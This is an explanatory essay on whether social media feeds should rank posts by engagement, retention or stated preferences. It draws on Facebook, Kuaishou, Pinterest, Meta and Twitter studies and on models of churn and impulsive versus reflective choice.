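Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come closer to breaking the platform's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". A 2019 analysis by Facebook found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality under the company's scoring system. In another Facebook analysis, from 2020, users were more likely to call posts "bad for the world" if the posts were among the 1% or 2% that reached the most people.

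When Facebook began publishing lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links, the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, found that 60% to 80% failed basic checks, for example because the account was anonymous or the material was copied. It is hard to judge whether that rate is high without running the same checks on ordinary posts.

Cunningham points out that this kind of evidence can mislead if it covers only the posts that users saw. Suppose engagement and quality are unrelated across all the posts on a platform, but the ranking pushes low-quality posts down. A low-quality post will then reach users only if its predicted engagement is unusually high, so the low-quality posts that users see will look especially engaging. It is unclear whether the 2019 analysis covered all available posts or only those that users saw. Workshop participants knew about the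 problem and still thought there was often enough evidence of a real negative link between engagement and quality.

There is good reason to expect a gap between engagement and quality, because engagement records an immediate reaction. That is enough to judge whether a joke is funny, but not whether a claim about a vaccine is true. Cunningham compares ranking by engagement to selling apples by their looks, which would leave shops full of beautiful apples with no taste.

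He also gives a small model of how this works with news. Honest publishers choose their most appealing true headlines, while dishonest publishers can invent any headline. Readers learn to distrust headlines that sound too good, and dishonest publishers adjust until all headlines above a certain level of appeal are equally worth clicking. If that level is 2, a headline with an appeal of 4 is true half the time and one with an appeal of 8 is true a quarter of the time. Headlines below 2 are all true, but fewer people click on them. Ranking by clicks therefore puts the only headlines that might be false at the top, even if readers are exactly as sceptical as they should be.

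Clickbait and spam tend to drive users away in the long run, so a platform has a commercial reason to filter them out. Cunningham separates them from what he calls sensitive content, such as nudity, abuse, hate speech and extreme partisanship. Sensitive content often increases both engagement and retention, so a platform that removes it can lose users. Platforms limit it anyway, partly on principle and partly because it causes trouble with advertisers, app stores and regulators. He estimates that platforms often spend around 5% of their total costs on moderation, although it typically changes retention by 0.1% or less.

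In two cases, a chronological feed contained more bad posts than the ranked feed, although it should contain fewer if engaging posts are often bad. In experiments during the 2020 US election, a chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. In Twitter's holdout group, which saw a chronological feed, the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher than in the ranked feed.

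Cunningham and colleagues explain that the ranked feeds in both cases also contained quality filters. The experiments therefore compared date order with engagement predictions and filters together, and the combination gave the cleaner feed. To isolate the effect of the engagement predictions, the companies would have needed a third group with engagement ranking and no filters. Facebook's holdout with fewer quality terms came close to this, but its public results cover how active people were, not what they saw.

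### The case for ranking by engagement

Cunningham writes that company leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to increase it. They rank by engagement because that is what a model can predict for a single post. Engagement is also directly useful to a social network, because a comment from one user gives another a reason to come back.

Engagement is also an easier target to defend inside a company than quality, because predicting clicks is a well-defined technical problem, while judging quality invites accusations of paternalism or political bias. Cunningham reports that by 2020 Facebook's feed engineers had instructions to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to speak only of what users prefer.

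A better defence of ranking by engagement is that people don't have time to read everything they follow. Suppose a woman follows 300 accounts that publish 800 posts a day, and she has time to read 40, so any order will hide most of them. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often and whoever posted just before she opened the app. If her sister announced a pregnancy at four in the morning, the news may be 500 posts down by lunchtime. An engagement-based ranking would probably put it near the top, because she nearly always likes and comments on her sister's posts. Cunningham notes that people have long used bestseller lists and box-office charts for the same reason, since a random selection of everything available would waste their time.

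Some evidence suggests that engagement helps to find what people care about. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, people's reposts matched their stated values about as well as the accounts they chose to follow did. Cunningham says that when platforms ask users whether a post was worth their time, or whether they want more like it, the answers usually correlate strongly with engagement. These surveys also have limits, because people often rate misinformation as "informative".

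The defence of ranking by engagement is strongest against date order and random selection, and weaker on which kinds of engagement should count. A woman who comments on all her sister's posts may also comment on everything her brother-in-law writes about politics, usually to disagree with him. If the model predicts only whether she will comment, both relatives' posts get the same credit for a comment.

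## Churn and retention as the target of ranking

A company that ranks posts by predicted comments hopes that people who comment will also come back. Several companies have tried to train their recommenders more directly on return visits, because even a small fall in churn is worth a lot of money.

### The arithmetic of churn

Suppose a subscription service loses the same share of its subscribers, *c*, every month. Everyone who joins pays for the first month, a share 1 − *c* pays for the second, (1 − *c*)² for the third, and so on. The average number of months is

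$$1 + (1-c) + (1-c)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{c}$$

With monthly churn of 5%, the average subscriber stays for 20 months. If churn falls to 4%, the average stay is 25 months, so each new subscriber brings in 25% more revenue. If 100,000 people join every month, the service also levels off at 2.5 million subscribers instead of 2 million, because at those sizes as many people leave as join.

Subscribers differ in how likely they are to leave. Suppose half of them have a 2% chance of leaving each month and the other half 8%. Churn starts at 5%, but the average stay is 31 months, instead of the 20 it would be if everyone had a 5% chance. After a year, nearly two-thirds of the higher-risk half have left, and churn among the remaining subscribers is down to 3.9%. No subscriber has become less likely to leave, so a company would be wrong to credit its recommender with the fall.

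The formula also assumes that people who leave don't return. That is a reasonable approximation for cancelled subscriptions, but less so for silent churn, where someone stops opening a free app.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users, buys advertisements to bring back lapsed users. *Break the Inaccessible Boundary* (Ma, Yang et al., 2026) describes the model that helps it decide how much to bid for each advertisement. The model predicts how often a lapsed user would open the app after returning. This depends partly on what she would watch, which is not yet known, so the engineers trained the model to estimate her future viewing from her profile and history. In an A/B test, the new model brought back 20% more devices that still had the app and 34% more that had uninstalled it.

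### Netflix's figures

The best-known figures on recommendations and churn come from *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015), by Netflix executives Gomez-Uribe and Hunt. They wrote that monthly churn was in the low single digits and that much of it came from failed payments, not decisions to cancel. In the same passage, which Best Practice AI quotes, they said years of work on personalisation and recommendations had cut churn by several percentage points. They thought the combined effect saved more than $1 billion a year.

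Netflix had about 65 million members at the time, so the saving comes to roughly $15 per member per year. This is the company's own estimate, and it is hard to check from outside because the catalogue and the competition also changed over those years. The simulation by Zielnicki and colleagues estimated how much less people would watch with a simpler recommender, not how many would cancel, so it doesn't confirm or refute the saving. Quartz reports that Netflix has never publicly updated the figure, although it now has 325 million subscribers.

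The executives also wrote that retention was already so high that only "a very meaningful improvement" could change it by even 0.1%, according to Fox Business' *How Netflix's AI Saves It $1 Billion Every Year*. If monthly churn is 2%, cutting it by 0.1 percentage points lengthens the average stay from 50 months to almost 53. With 65 million members, 65,000 fewer would leave each month. A change this small is valuable but hard to detect in an A/B test.

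### When engagement and retention diverge

In Facebook's holdout with fewer quality filters, activity rose at first and later fell. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell and then recovered. A test lasting a week or two would probably have favoured the wrong version in both cases.

A small rise in churn could produce a reversal like Facebook's. Suppose clickbait makes each remaining user 0.4% more active but raises monthly churn from 5% to 5.1%. After one month, a group shown clickbait still has more total activity than a group without it. It falls behind during the fourth month, and after two years its activity is 2.1% lower, because the extra departures keep adding up while the gain from clickbait stays the same.

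Cunningham writes that company leaders would give up many daily users in the short term if they were confident of having more in the long term. They rarely face such a clear choice, because most ranking changes move engagement and retention in the same direction.

Past data can mislead too. If people who bookmark many posts return more often, it may be only because they were keener to begin with. Cunningham and colleagues report that estimates from such data are more precise than those from experiments, but are biased by hidden differences between users that are hard to correct for.

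### Learning from the time between visits

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kuaishou has used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns which earn the most reward over time. Each time a user requests more videos, existing models predict eight responses, such as watch time, likes and comments. The program chooses a weight between 0 and 4 for each prediction, and the app shows the six videos with the highest combined scores. The weights in the value function therefore vary between users and between requests.

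When the user leaves and later reopens the app, the program records the time she was away. It tries to minimise

$$T_1 + 0.95\,T_2 + 0.95^2\,T_3 + \dots$$

where *T*₁ is the time until her next visit, *T*₂ the time between that visit and the one after, and so on. Later gaps count for less.

The time between visits is a noisy signal, since a user may stay away for a week just because she is busy. The engineers therefore divided each gap by an estimate of how long the user would normally be away. Very active users come back quickly whatever they see, so the engineers trained separate programs for more and less active users. The reward for a return visit also arrives hours or days after the user watches the videos, so they added an immediate reward for watch time and interactions. The finished system still optimised engagement along with return visits.

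In a live test, users opened the app 0.45% more often than under a standard method of searching for good weights, once the results had settled after about 100 days. The share who returned the next day rose by 0.053%. Both measures improved slowly for 80 days and then sharply, so a short test would have missed much of the benefit.

Kuaishou has since applied the idea to its search engine. In *SaFRO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a ranked list gets no satisfaction reward if the user rewords her query straight afterwards, which suggests that she didn't find what she wanted. Otherwise, the reward is higher if she searches again sooner than she usually does, and if she searches the next day. In a two-month test on 10% of search traffic, people reworded 0.3% fewer queries and watched 0.6% more video than with a system built for engagement, and the gap in retention kept widening.

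Treating an early return as a sign of satisfaction makes less sense for search than for a feed. Someone who looks up how to descale a kettle and finds a clear answer may have no reason to search again for days. That search would get a lower reward than the same search by someone who then looked up something else to pass the time.

### Proxies for coming back

Pinterest, where users save images called pins to personal boards, has looked for early actions that tend to precede a user's return to the platform. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) uses saving a pin and later revisiting it. Users tap on about 9% of saved pins within a week. The engineers trained the ranking model to predict whether a user would save and revisit each pin, and gave this prediction 1.27 times the weight of a predicted save.

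They then ran a two-month A/B test with about 24 million users. People in the new group saved 0.94% more pins and spent 0.39% more time on Pinterest. Saves rose most for topics such as beauty and architecture, where the model predicted that people would come back to what they had saved, and tended to fall for finance and health. If someone saved a stretching routine, learned it and did it every morning without looking at the pin again, this measure would count the save as a failure.

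Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) searched for proxies more systematically in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. They looked at people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. They started with 174 measures of what people did on the day between the two periods, and trained a model to pick out the measures that predicted this increase.

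People who clicked on many pins or browsed many topics were more likely to become regular users, but this was mainly because they had seen more pins. After adjusting for that, the engineers found that light browsing across many topics predicted a lower chance of becoming a regular user, while saving pins and following a chain of related ones still predicted a higher chance. The model was only moderately accurate. Given one person who became a regular user and one who didn't, it would have correctly identified which was which 65% to 70% of the time.

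The engineers turned these findings into rewards. One gave a pin credit for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session, with less credit the more steps in between. Another rewarded engagement with pins unlike anything in the user's history. This raised the share of weekly users with at least two kinds of interest by 0.18%.

All these rewards are still based on engagement. Pinterest has become more selective about which actions it counts, based on evidence that some of them predict whether a user will return. That evidence is weaker than the A/B results, because people who were already growing more interested in Pinterest would probably save more pins and return more often.

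### Asking people whether they will return

Another approach is to ask users whether they expect to return. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), all at Meta, surveyed users of a large social media platform in 18 countries. After a randomly chosen video, which the user might have watched or skipped, the app asked how likely they were to return to see more posts like it. It asked other users either whether the video was worth their time or how well it matched their interests.

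The researchers then tried to predict who would return the next day. Their model, which used past behaviour and other data about the user and the video, was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%. Neither of the other answers improved the prediction significantly, so knowing whether a person thought a video was worth her time helped little in predicting her return.

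Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model on the roughly 64,000 responses to estimate everyone else's answers, as YouTube does with its star ratings. The platform moved a video up if the estimated chance of a positive answer was above 76% and down if it was below 38%. In a 14-day test, skips fell by 0.19% and "not interested" clicks by 2.6%. The researchers acknowledge that such a short test can't show the long-term value to users.

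The table compares the effects on return visits in the four feed experiments.

| What the system rewarded | Length of test | Effect on return visits |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter time between visits (Kuaishou) | More than 100 days | Daily active users +0.2% |
| Saving a pin and revisiting it (Pinterest) | 2 months | Active users +0.1% |
| Saves and similar actions later in the session (Pinterest) | 3 to 4 weeks | Weekly active users +0.1% |
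| Stated intention to return (Meta) | 14 days | Sessions per user +0.03% |

The margin of error on Meta's result is ±0.026%, so the true effect could be close to zero. All four effects are much smaller than the 1% to 9% increase in daily users that Cunningham attributes to ranking by engagement. For a service with 400 million daily users, though, 0.2% is still 800,000 people a day.

### When the average rises because people leave

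A system can improve its average results by serving some users so badly that they leave. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences*, give an abstract example with two kinds of content and two kinds of user. Suppose a music service offers metal and pop, and half its users are metal fans and half are pop fans. Metal fans like 95% of metal songs and 79% of pop songs. Pop fans like 10% of metal songs and 81% of pop songs. The service has these figures but can't tell which kind of fan is listening. A listener leaves for good after the first song she dislikes.

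A short-sighted service plays whatever the listener is most likely to enjoy next. The average chance of a like is 80% for pop and 52.5% for metal, so it plays pop. If she likes the song, she is slightly more likely than before to be a pop fan, so the service plays pop again and never switches to metal.

If a listener likes each song with probability *p*, the expected number of likes before she leaves is *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + …, which equals *p*/(1 − *p*). This gives the following average likes per listener:

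| | Metal fans | Pop fans | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play pop | 3.76 | 4.26 | 4.01 |
| Always play metal | 19 | 0.11 | 9.55 |

Playing only metal more than doubles the average, and Keinan and Ben-Porat show that no policy achieves a higher one. The gain is so large for the same reason that small cuts in churn are valuable. A metal fan's chance of leaving after each song falls from 21% to 5%, so she stays far longer. But nine out of ten pop fans leave after the first song.

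The result doesn't depend on an even split. By the same formula, playing only metal gives a higher average than playing only pop as long as metal fans make up more than about 21% of users. A service could lose most of the other 79% after one song and still report an improvement.

Keinan and Ben-Porat call the average number of likes "social welfare". It counts every like equally, so 15 more likes for a metal fan easily outweigh 4 fewer for a pop fan. One could defend this because radio stations specialise too and a pop fan can find another, but that defence is weaker if she would lose something she can't easily get elsewhere, such as contact with friends who use the same service. A company that cared most about the worse-served group would play pop, which gives each group at least 3.76 likes.

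With data on individuals, the service could play metal to metal fans and pop to pop fans, for an average of 11.6 likes. But it has to learn which kind of fan each user is, and the most informative test, playing a metal song, also drives pop fans away. Real users usually put up with more than one bad recommendation, so a real service has more chances to learn.

Pinterest had a similar but much milder problem. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for pins that people opened and closed within a second, and overall results for the home feed improved. Longer measurement, however, showed that retention and engagement were falling among less active users. Half a second was a better cut-off for these users, and with separate cut-offs the trend in active users was positive for both groups. The engineers found the problem only because they had looked at the groups separately. Participants in the workshop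 that Cunningham and colleagues describe made the related point that a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them.

### Learning from those who stayed

People who leave also stop contributing data. If the music service always plays metal, a metal fan hears 20 songs on average before leaving and a pop fan hears 1.1. Pop fans are half of all users but account for 5% of the listening records. In those records, listeners liked 91% of the songs they heard, compared with 80% when the service played only pop. An engineer who compared these percentages would conclude that people prefer metal.

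*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models this kind of distortion on a service where new users keep arriving. The chance that a user leaves in a given period depends on the quality of their recommendations and on a personal tendency to stay, which the service can't observe. In one version, four types of user arrive in equal numbers. Once arrivals and departures balance, the type most likely to stay makes up 56% of current users, and the type most likely to leave makes up 6%.

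Ma, who works at the review site Yelp, uses the model to show how an A/B test can mislead. Suppose a new algorithm raises recommendation quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.44 for the worse-served half of new arrivals and lowers it from 0.75 to 0.70 for the rest. At first fewer people leave and average quality rises, so the change would pass a test that ended after one period. The number of users grows for two periods and stays above its old level until the seventh, but eventually settles 3.5% below it. The improvement has most of its effect quickly, but the small loss of quality gradually shrinks the larger group of well-served users.

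The distortion also affects the retention systems. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that very active users save far more pins, so Pinterest's model has little data on how less active users revisit the pins they save. Kuaishou's separate programs for more and less active users partly address this. Meta's researchers made sure to survey both active and less active users, but people who had already left could not answer.

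A company can reduce the bias by following everyone who joined in a given month, including those who left, and giving each person equal weight. The music service could look only at the first song each new listener heard. By that measure, the switch from pop to metal would have cut the share of listeners who liked that song from 80% to 52.5%.

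## Whether behaviour shows what people want

In February 2026 Mark Zuckerberg testified in a Los Angeles trial over whether social media platforms deliberately addict and harm children. He defended the "basic assumption" that "if something is valuable, people will use it more" (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*). The opposing lawyer asked whether people also tend to use something more if it is addictive. "I'm not sure what to say to that," Zuckerberg replied. "I don't think that applies here." The Daily Journal reports that he also called time spent a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable.

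Zuckerberg's assumption goes from value to use. A company that judges its feed by usage figures has to reason the other way, from use to value, and the lawyer's question was about other things that could raise use. The usual support for this step is revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. Applied to a feed, the argument runs as follows:

1. People choose what they value.
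2. Engaging with an item is a choice.
3. So the more people engage with a feed, the more value they get from it.

The argument that behaviour shows what people want is appealing. Someone who spends an evening on chess videos has given up everything else she could have done with that time. The company doesn't have to ask her why, or decide for her whether chess is worthwhile.

### Testing the argument

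*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives a counterexample to the first premise. A guest at a party eats almost a whole bowl of potato chips without quite meaning to. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right to refill it.

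*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports something similar among Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants said they wanted high-quality news, but in a mock feed they often engaged with posts from sources that the rating service NewsGuard considers unreliable. Of the 38 people who passed the attention check and used social media for news, only 4 showed no gap between what they said and what they did. The participants were paid survey-takers reacting to an artificial feed, so the true share could be quite different.

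As for the second premise, some engagement is more of a choice than the rest. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts on calm music while she works. Autoplay moves on to a singer she loves but finds distracting, and she keeps listening. She chose to open the app and play the first track, but the log also records everything she heard afterwards as engagement.

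People can also choose only from what they see, and the ranking affects even their more deliberate choices. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, some users of the chronological feed switched to the algorithmic one for seven weeks. Afterwards, 11.7% of them followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Users chose which accounts to follow, but the ranking partly shaped those choices, so they are weak evidence that it matched what these users wanted beforehand.

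Even if people always choose what is best for them, maximising engagement may not maximise the value they get, because a choice shows which option someone preferred but not by how much. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who never act on impulse and always pick the best option available. Popular items give everyone a modest benefit. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few people, but everyone else would usually be better off doing something else. If the fans are rare enough, a service that maximises engagement shows only popular items. It could instead show one item of each kind at first and keep offering niche items to people who seem to like them. In the model, for a service that plans far ahead, this lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises the total value to users by 53%.

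The size of that gain depends on an extreme assumption. If one user in a hundred is a fan of niche items, the model sets the value of a niche item to her at 99 units, compared with 1 for a popular item. Besbes and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with other distributions of tastes, where ignoring niche items increased engagement very little and greatly reduced the value users received.

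### A model with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so any failure to do so in their model comes from how the platform interprets behaviour, not from the pursuit of profit.

They divide each user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen. The reflective self thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. Four quantities describe what happens next:

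- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- *W* is the value of what she would otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that her reflective self still wants more. The paper calls this the content's span.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to her impulsive self, so that she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The paper calls this moreishness.

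A session has two phases. In the first, she is still getting something out of it. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, by the same arithmetic that gives the length of a subscription from its churn rate, and each item leaves her better off by *v* − *W*. Then her reflective self has had enough, but she continues until an item fails to hook her. This second phase lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Each of them costs her *W*, because she gains nothing and loses the time. Adding the two phases together gives

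$$\text{utility} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

$$\text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9. She wants ten items and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform increases the moreishness of its content and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items she wants | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
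| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

A company that treated session length as a sign of value would see steady improvement down the whole table. Just beyond 5/6, a visit would leave her worse off than staying away, so her reflective self stops opening the app and session length drops from 15 to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey" and point out that people who publicly announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

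The platform could instead have lengthened sessions by raising *q* from 0.9 to about 0.93 and leaving *p* at zero. She would then have wanted 14 items, and her utility would have risen from 5 to 7. Raising *p* to 0.8 also gives a 14-item session, but with a utility of 1. An A/B test would show the same 40% rise in session length in both cases. Measuring session length more precisely wouldn't distinguish them, because the averages are the same. The number of people who open the app is more informative, because in this model the reflective self decides whether to open it.

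Sessions can also get longer and leave a user worse off without any impulsive behaviour. Suppose a platform replaces single repair videos with series that take longer to reach the point. If *q* rises to 0.95 while *v* falls to 1.2, she watches 20 items instead of 10, but her utility falls from 5 to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, the most engaging content is either more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value per item.

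A platform shouldn't necessarily remove everything moreish, because very funny videos may be both harder to stop watching and more worth watching. Suppose that value, *v*, equals 1.5 + *p*, where *p* is moreishness. As *p* rises, the user's utility climbs from 5 to a peak of about 9.7, when *p* is 0.68 and sessions last about 12 items. Up to that point, a platform that maximised engagement would be helping her. But it would keep raising *p* to 0.93, where sessions last 24 items and her utility is zero.

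Engagement is a sound guide to what users want if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Suppose that no item has more than a 5% chance of hooking the user's impulsive self, that the average value of every kind of content is within 0.02 of 1.5, and that the best session for the user would last ten items. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a bound which implies that choosing content for engagement then reduces her utility, which would otherwise be about 5, by at most 0.48. These conditions might hold for a library of cookery lessons, but they seem less likely to hold for a feed that mixes lessons, gossip and arguments, however accurately the platform predicts clicks.

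A company can look for signs of which case it is in, but it needs more data than the ordinary log contains. It can ask people how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also moreish. The company can also interrupt some sessions with a suggested break. People who still want to watch will carry on, and people who were only drifting are more likely to leave, so many departures suggest that the content is moreish.

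Defenders of engagement could reply that a user who dislikes what her feed has become can stop clicking on it. Shirali examines when this would work, using a similar model in which the reflective self decides whether to open an item and the impulsive self decides how long to stay. Suppose tempting items hold her for 20 minutes and worthwhile ones for 10. An algorithm that maximises minutes will favour the worthwhile items only if she refuses more than half of the tempting ones. Each time she refuses, she gives up a little enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Only users who plan far enough ahead benefit from doing this, and the rest end up with the feed that best serves the algorithm's objective. Shirali finds that users need much less foresight if they can send even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest.

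### An audit of Twitter

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's ranking showed people with what they said they wanted. The participants were 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, each installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-based timeline. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the participant's chronological timeline. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Some took part more than once, for a total of 1,730 completed surveys.

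For each tweet, participants rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered the tweet political, they also said which way it leaned and whether it attacked people on the other side. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They expressed the differences in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much the chronological timelines varied between participants.

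| Measure | Chronological | Engagement-based | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 SD |
| Tweets hostile to the other political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only (−1 to 1) | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 SD |

Participants also felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets from the engagement-based timeline (by 0.17 standard deviations). They felt angrier, and slightly happier, sadder and more anxious. The ranking seems to have selected tweets that produced a reaction of any kind. Among political tweets, 62% in the engagement-based timeline expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological one.

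The last two rows of the table matter most for revealed preference. Across all tweets, participants slightly preferred the ones the algorithm chose, so the audit doesn't show that engagement is useless as a guide. For political tweets, they somewhat preferred the ones from the chronological timeline. But their average answer for the political tweets the algorithm chose was still well above zero, so people mostly wanted to see tweets like those too.

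The researchers did not record which of these tweets each person clicked on or replied to. The evidence that behaviour favoured the engagement-based timeline comes from Twitter's own experiments, in which that timeline increased the time people spent on Twitter. The comparison is therefore between whole timelines, and it can't show that anyone clicked on a tweet and wished they hadn't seen it. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users, and answering questions about twenty tweets may have tired people.

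The timeline also may not have reflected only engagement. Tweets by Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, appeared 1,387 times in the participants' engagement-based timelines and 151 times in the chronological ones. At the time, the news site Platformer alleged that Twitter had artificially boosted his posts, which Musk denied. According to Leibniz-HBI researcher Gregor Wiedemann, earlier published versions of the code directly showed a preference for Musk's posts.

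Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the same data and found that the algorithm increased the visibility of right-leaning accounts more than left-leaning ones. The difference disappeared once they accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified and whether Musk had replied to it or retweeted it. Some of the political pattern in the audit may therefore come from Musk's prominence rather than users' clicks.

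Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty they had rated. This timeline had less anger and less political hostility than the engagement-based one. But almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both timelines, and the new one had fewer tweets from political opponents. Ranking by what people say they want may therefore show them more views they agree with.

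The simulation had only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so few may have been civil ones from the other side. The researchers also tried ranking the less hostile tweet first when someone wanted two tweets equally. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. However, it adds a judgement about hostility that the participants had not made.

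### Later audits

X has replaced the ranking system that Milli and colleagues studied and now uses the Grok-based model, PPC Land reported. Later research on older versions of the system supports some of the audit's findings. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) lists recent audits that found X amplified political posts, posts from low-credibility sources, and emotionally charged or toxic posts.

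In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithmic feed contained 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed. After seven weeks, switching to the algorithmic feed had no detectable effect on people's wellbeing or on their feelings towards the opposing party. So the hostility that Milli's participants felt straight after reading a tweet may not last. The algorithm also increased engagement without measurably increasing people's satisfaction with their lives, although a questionnaire about life in general could easily miss a small benefit.

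Ranking may also have a small effect compared with users' own decisions. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) examined Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections, just before the platform changed substantially under Musk. The algorithm affected how partisan and how reliable the posts in a feed were, but both differed much more between groups of users who followed different accounts. Following an account is also behaviour, so part of users' behaviour did reflect a considered choice.

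### Problems with asking people

Stated preferences are hard to interpret too. A viewer can say in a survey that she wants more documentaries without having to watch any. If she then picks a comedy, she gives up an hour that she could have spent on a documentary, which is a reason to take her choice more seriously than her survey answer.

When asked what they want, people may also describe the person they would like to be. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by asking 20 of their participants to design a news feed for an invented person. The participants favoured accuracy and variety, and they considered the results more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. But it is easier to hold high standards for a stranger's reading than for one's own. The participants also blamed ranking algorithms for the gap between what they said they wanted and what they clicked on, an explanation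 that makes them look better.

Survey answers also depend on the question. Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like the one in front of them. Someone might say yes to an earthquake report that upset her and no to a joke she enjoyed but wouldn't want to hear again. In Meta's surveys, answers to the question about returning predicted return visits better than answers about whether a video was worth people's time. A company that ranks by "what users say they want" has to choose which of these questions to use.

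People also find it hard to describe their own tastes accurately, as *Compass* (2026) points out. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 news readers with the articles they clicked on. For 77% of them, the category they read most was among their stated interests, but the rest of their reading matched less well. The cosine similarity between stated interests and clicks, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.45 for news categories and 0.08 for publishers.

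*When Exposure Is Not Attention* takes this mismatch to mean that stated interests miss the variety of what people read in different situations. A critic of engagement could use the same figures to argue that readers had strayed from what they care about. Neither this mismatch nor the gap that Kim and colleagues found is enough to show which measure is at fault.

Overriding people's behaviour can also be paternalistic. If a man taps on celebrity gossip every day but has asked for less of it, a platform that shows him less is following his instructions. If the platform shows him less because its staff consider gossip worthless, it is replacing his judgement with theirs. Survey-based ranking usually falls between these cases, because a model predicts from other people's answers that he would regret the gossip, though he may never have thought so himself.

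Ranking by engagement isn't neutral either, because the company's weights decide how much his taps on gossip count against the dozen astronomers he follows.

### Which self has the better claim

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. They state that this is an assumption, and it has a large effect on their results. With *p* at 0.8, the user watches four extra items, which reduces her utility from 5 to 1. The impulsive self enjoyed those items, but the formula leaves out that enjoyment. Counting it as 0.8 per item would raise her utility to 4.2 and remove most of the harm.

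There are good reasons to give the reflective self more weight. It can compare an hour of videos with an hour of sleep, while the impulsive self compares the next video only with stopping. The reflective self also has to live with the consequences. Someone who sets a break reminder on her own phone is acting on a second-order desire, a desire about her own desires. She accepts a small inconvenience to do so, which makes her choice better evidence of what she wants than a survey answer.

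But reflection isn't always wiser or kinder. Someone who says she ought to read more foreign news may be repeating what people around her admire, and a tired person may be right to want something silly. Milli and colleagues discuss a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which found that ranking by stated preference showed people less from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. For political groups, Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference showed people more from their own side, which suggests that people favour that side partly on reflection.

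Neither people's impulses nor their considered views deserve priority on every question. Impulse is a good guide to which of two clips is funnier, because the immediate reaction is most of what matters, but a poor guide to when to stop watching. Cristos Goodrow, the YouTube engineer who stayed up late watching random videos, may have enjoyed every one and still been right that he could have spent the time better. A service could reasonably use his clicks to choose among videos, and give more weight to his considered view when deciding how many to play after midnight.

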